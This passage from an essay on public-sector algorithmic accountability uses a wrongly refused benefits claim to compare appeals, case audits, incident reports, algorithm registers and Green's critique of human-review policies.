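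Organisations also need to be able to find their logs. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have data retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Appeals

Of the instruments in the table, an appeal is the most likely to get the claimant the money. The tribunal can question the council, judge the refusal and replace it, so an appeal meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. The claimant may not need the log, since a letter from the employer proves that the job ended in March. The log matters more to other claimants because it shows that the error came from the system.

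An appeal can also leave the system unexamined. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court also required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

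Green objects that this is circular. If a score may inform only decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it, and if it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences. That goes a little too far, because a score can change some sentences without having changed the one under appeal. But the objection exposes a weakness of appeals. The court treated the judge's discretion as an answer to doubts about the tool's accuracy, without requiring evidence that judges can tell when the score is wrong. A tribunal might similarly uphold a refusal because a caseworker signed it.

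According to Holistic AI's *Section 4*, the claimant could also complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. A complaint might lead to an investigation of the system, but it wouldn't replace an appeal against the refusal.

### Faults that no single case reveals

Suppose the council refused 1,500 claims this year, 60 of them because the system ignored the date a job ended. If one in 20 of those claimants appeals, three cases reach the tribunal, perhaps months apart and before different judges, and each looks like an ordinary mistake. If an auditor instead has 300 randomly chosen refusals decided again, about 12 should be wrong for this reason. The auditor could then estimate that between about 35 and 100 of the 1,500 refusals had this error. Twelve files with the same mistake would also make its cause clear, and the council could use the version number in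 the log to find the rest.

Someone who knows what to look for can at least see this fault in an individual file, but other faults can't be found that way. Suppose the system estimates the monthly income of people with irregular work, and its estimates are typically off by about €100 in either direction. For people with several employers, they are also €15 too high on average. In a single file, the extra €15 can't be distinguished from normal error. The explanation would look reasonable, the log would be accurate, and a tribunal would probably find the estimate defensible. But across 500 such files, chance would typically move the average error by only about €4.50, so an excess of €15 would stand out. Only an audit of many cases can reveal a fault like this, and the auditor needs later tax records as well as the log.

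Public audits of AI are rarely that detailed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) questioned 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks. The auditors concluded that the Dutch government doesn't know whether many of its systems work as intended, and that organisations have an incentive to classify them as low-risk. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office said that organisations could avoid strict EU rules this way (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

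This is valuable because no single claimant could have discovered it. But the figures are based on organisations' reports about themselves, and no one re-decided a sample of their cases. This kind of audit could reveal that the benefits office had never tested its system, but not that the system ignores the date a job ended.

If the council learns of the fault from an appeal or an audit, it can alert others through an incident report. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents certain risks must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. The provider could then warn every other council that uses the same model, which neither the claimant nor the tribunal could do.

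Nobody can measure compliance yet, because the EU has postponed this duty. The nearest working example is California's new reports on self-driving cars, where sensors can detect events such as hard braking. Nothing automatically flags a wrong refusal of benefits, so the benefits office would have to discover the error, recognise it as more than one caseworker's slip, and report itself.

### Before the first claim

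An impact assessment is meant to find faults before an organisation starts using a system, which would have helped the claimant. Canada's questionnaire for federal departments is one example. A good assessment of the council's benefits system would check whether the payroll data show when a job ended.

The Dutch data protection authority found that only 5% of the 1,000 or so algorithms in the government's public register had a fundamental rights assessment, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. Organisations had chosen to make these algorithms public, so the share among unregistered ones may well be lower.

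The register has large gaps. The Dutch government introduced it after a scandal in which the authorities used algorithms to help identify potential benefit fraudsters and wrongly accused thousands of people. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems, or about 22, were in the register. Many of the 433 were experiments, but even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in regular use, the register would contain less than a fifth of those 120. The data protection authority reported that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and called for a legal duty to register.

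The United Kingdom made its register mandatory for central government. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that it covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples ranging from a tool for the Warm Home Discount, which helps people with energy bills, to the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts. According to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments had published records of all the relevant tools they had identified by the end of 2025, and the register had 125 records by April 2026. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how many tools the departments failed to identify. The Dutch figure is more informative about coverage because auditors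 compared the register with a separate list.

A claimant refused by a British council might still find no record, because the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard to the wider public sector. Once Article 26 applies, public authorities in the EU will not be allowed to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Even a complete entry would only show the claimant that the council uses a system to assess rent claims, though it might help a journalist or an auditor decide where to look. The UK's Government Digital Service studied in March 2026 whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but its summary in *Working in the open* doesn't include the results.

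### The case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that governments have put too much weight on the person who reviews each decision. The argument, based on a survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, has four steps:

1. The policies rely on reviewers to correct an algorithm's mistakes and to supply the judgement it lacks.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and shift the blame for harm to people who had little control over it.
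4. Institutions should therefore have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

To support the claim that people can't oversee algorithms effectively, Green cites London police officers who believed facial recognition matches about three times as often as the matches were right, and American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. A deeper problem is that governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask the same people to judge the predictions, which is harder than making one.

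The claim about blame relies on cases such as a wrongful arrest in Detroit, which followed a false match by facial recognition. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible for choosing to use it. In another case, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

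A statement that humans review decisions can also reassure readers of a public register. UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* reports that, according to the records, trained staff still make the final decision in every case where British civil servants use algorithms to speed up decisions. Green distrusts this kind of statement. Readers can't tell from it how many errors the staff catch, though it doesn't show that the tools are flawed.

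Under Green's proposal, an agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. The proposal would forbid some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm. For other uses, suitability would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show in experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

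### In defence of reviewing single cases

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants deployers to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. But it favours real-time oversight, which can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, and suggests a more selective role for reviewers. A benefits system should flag cases that don't fit its criteria, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, and refer them to a person. If the claimant had declared no earnings since March, such a rule would have sent this claim to a caseworker with a warning about the conflict instead of a recommendation to refuse.

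Another defence is that justice requires someone to consider each person's circumstances. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethical or contextual analysis, and agrees that such decisions should be made mainly or only by people. This argument therefore supports letting a caseworker decide whether to make a hardship payment more than it supports asking the caseworker to check an algorithm's decision.

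The second step of Green's argument is also weaker for benefits than for bail, because a caseworker can check facts rather than predict what someone will do. Grimon and Mills's trial in child protection suggests that people can add something even to predictions. But the caseworker in this example saw only a total on the screen and accepted the refusal, as Green would expect. The caseworker had no control over what the screen showed, but the office could have prevented the error by including the job's end date.

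Prior approval has weaknesses too. Green would require it only above a risk threshold, and Dutch organisations already have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Prior approval also can't fully replace accountability in Bovens's sense, which is retrospective. A city council with a veto can question an agency about its plans, but someone still has to answer for what happens afterwards.

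Green would still allow human review and would have agencies keep monitoring it after adoption, for instance by tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. The disagreement is therefore over whether a promise of human review should be enough to justify adopting a system. Green seems right that it shouldn't, because testing the benefits system on 100 old claims from people whose jobs had recently ended would probably have exposed the fault before it left anyone unable to pay rent. But if the payroll company had changed its file format a year after approval, and the end dates had disappeared only then, someone would have had to notice the fault in current claims.
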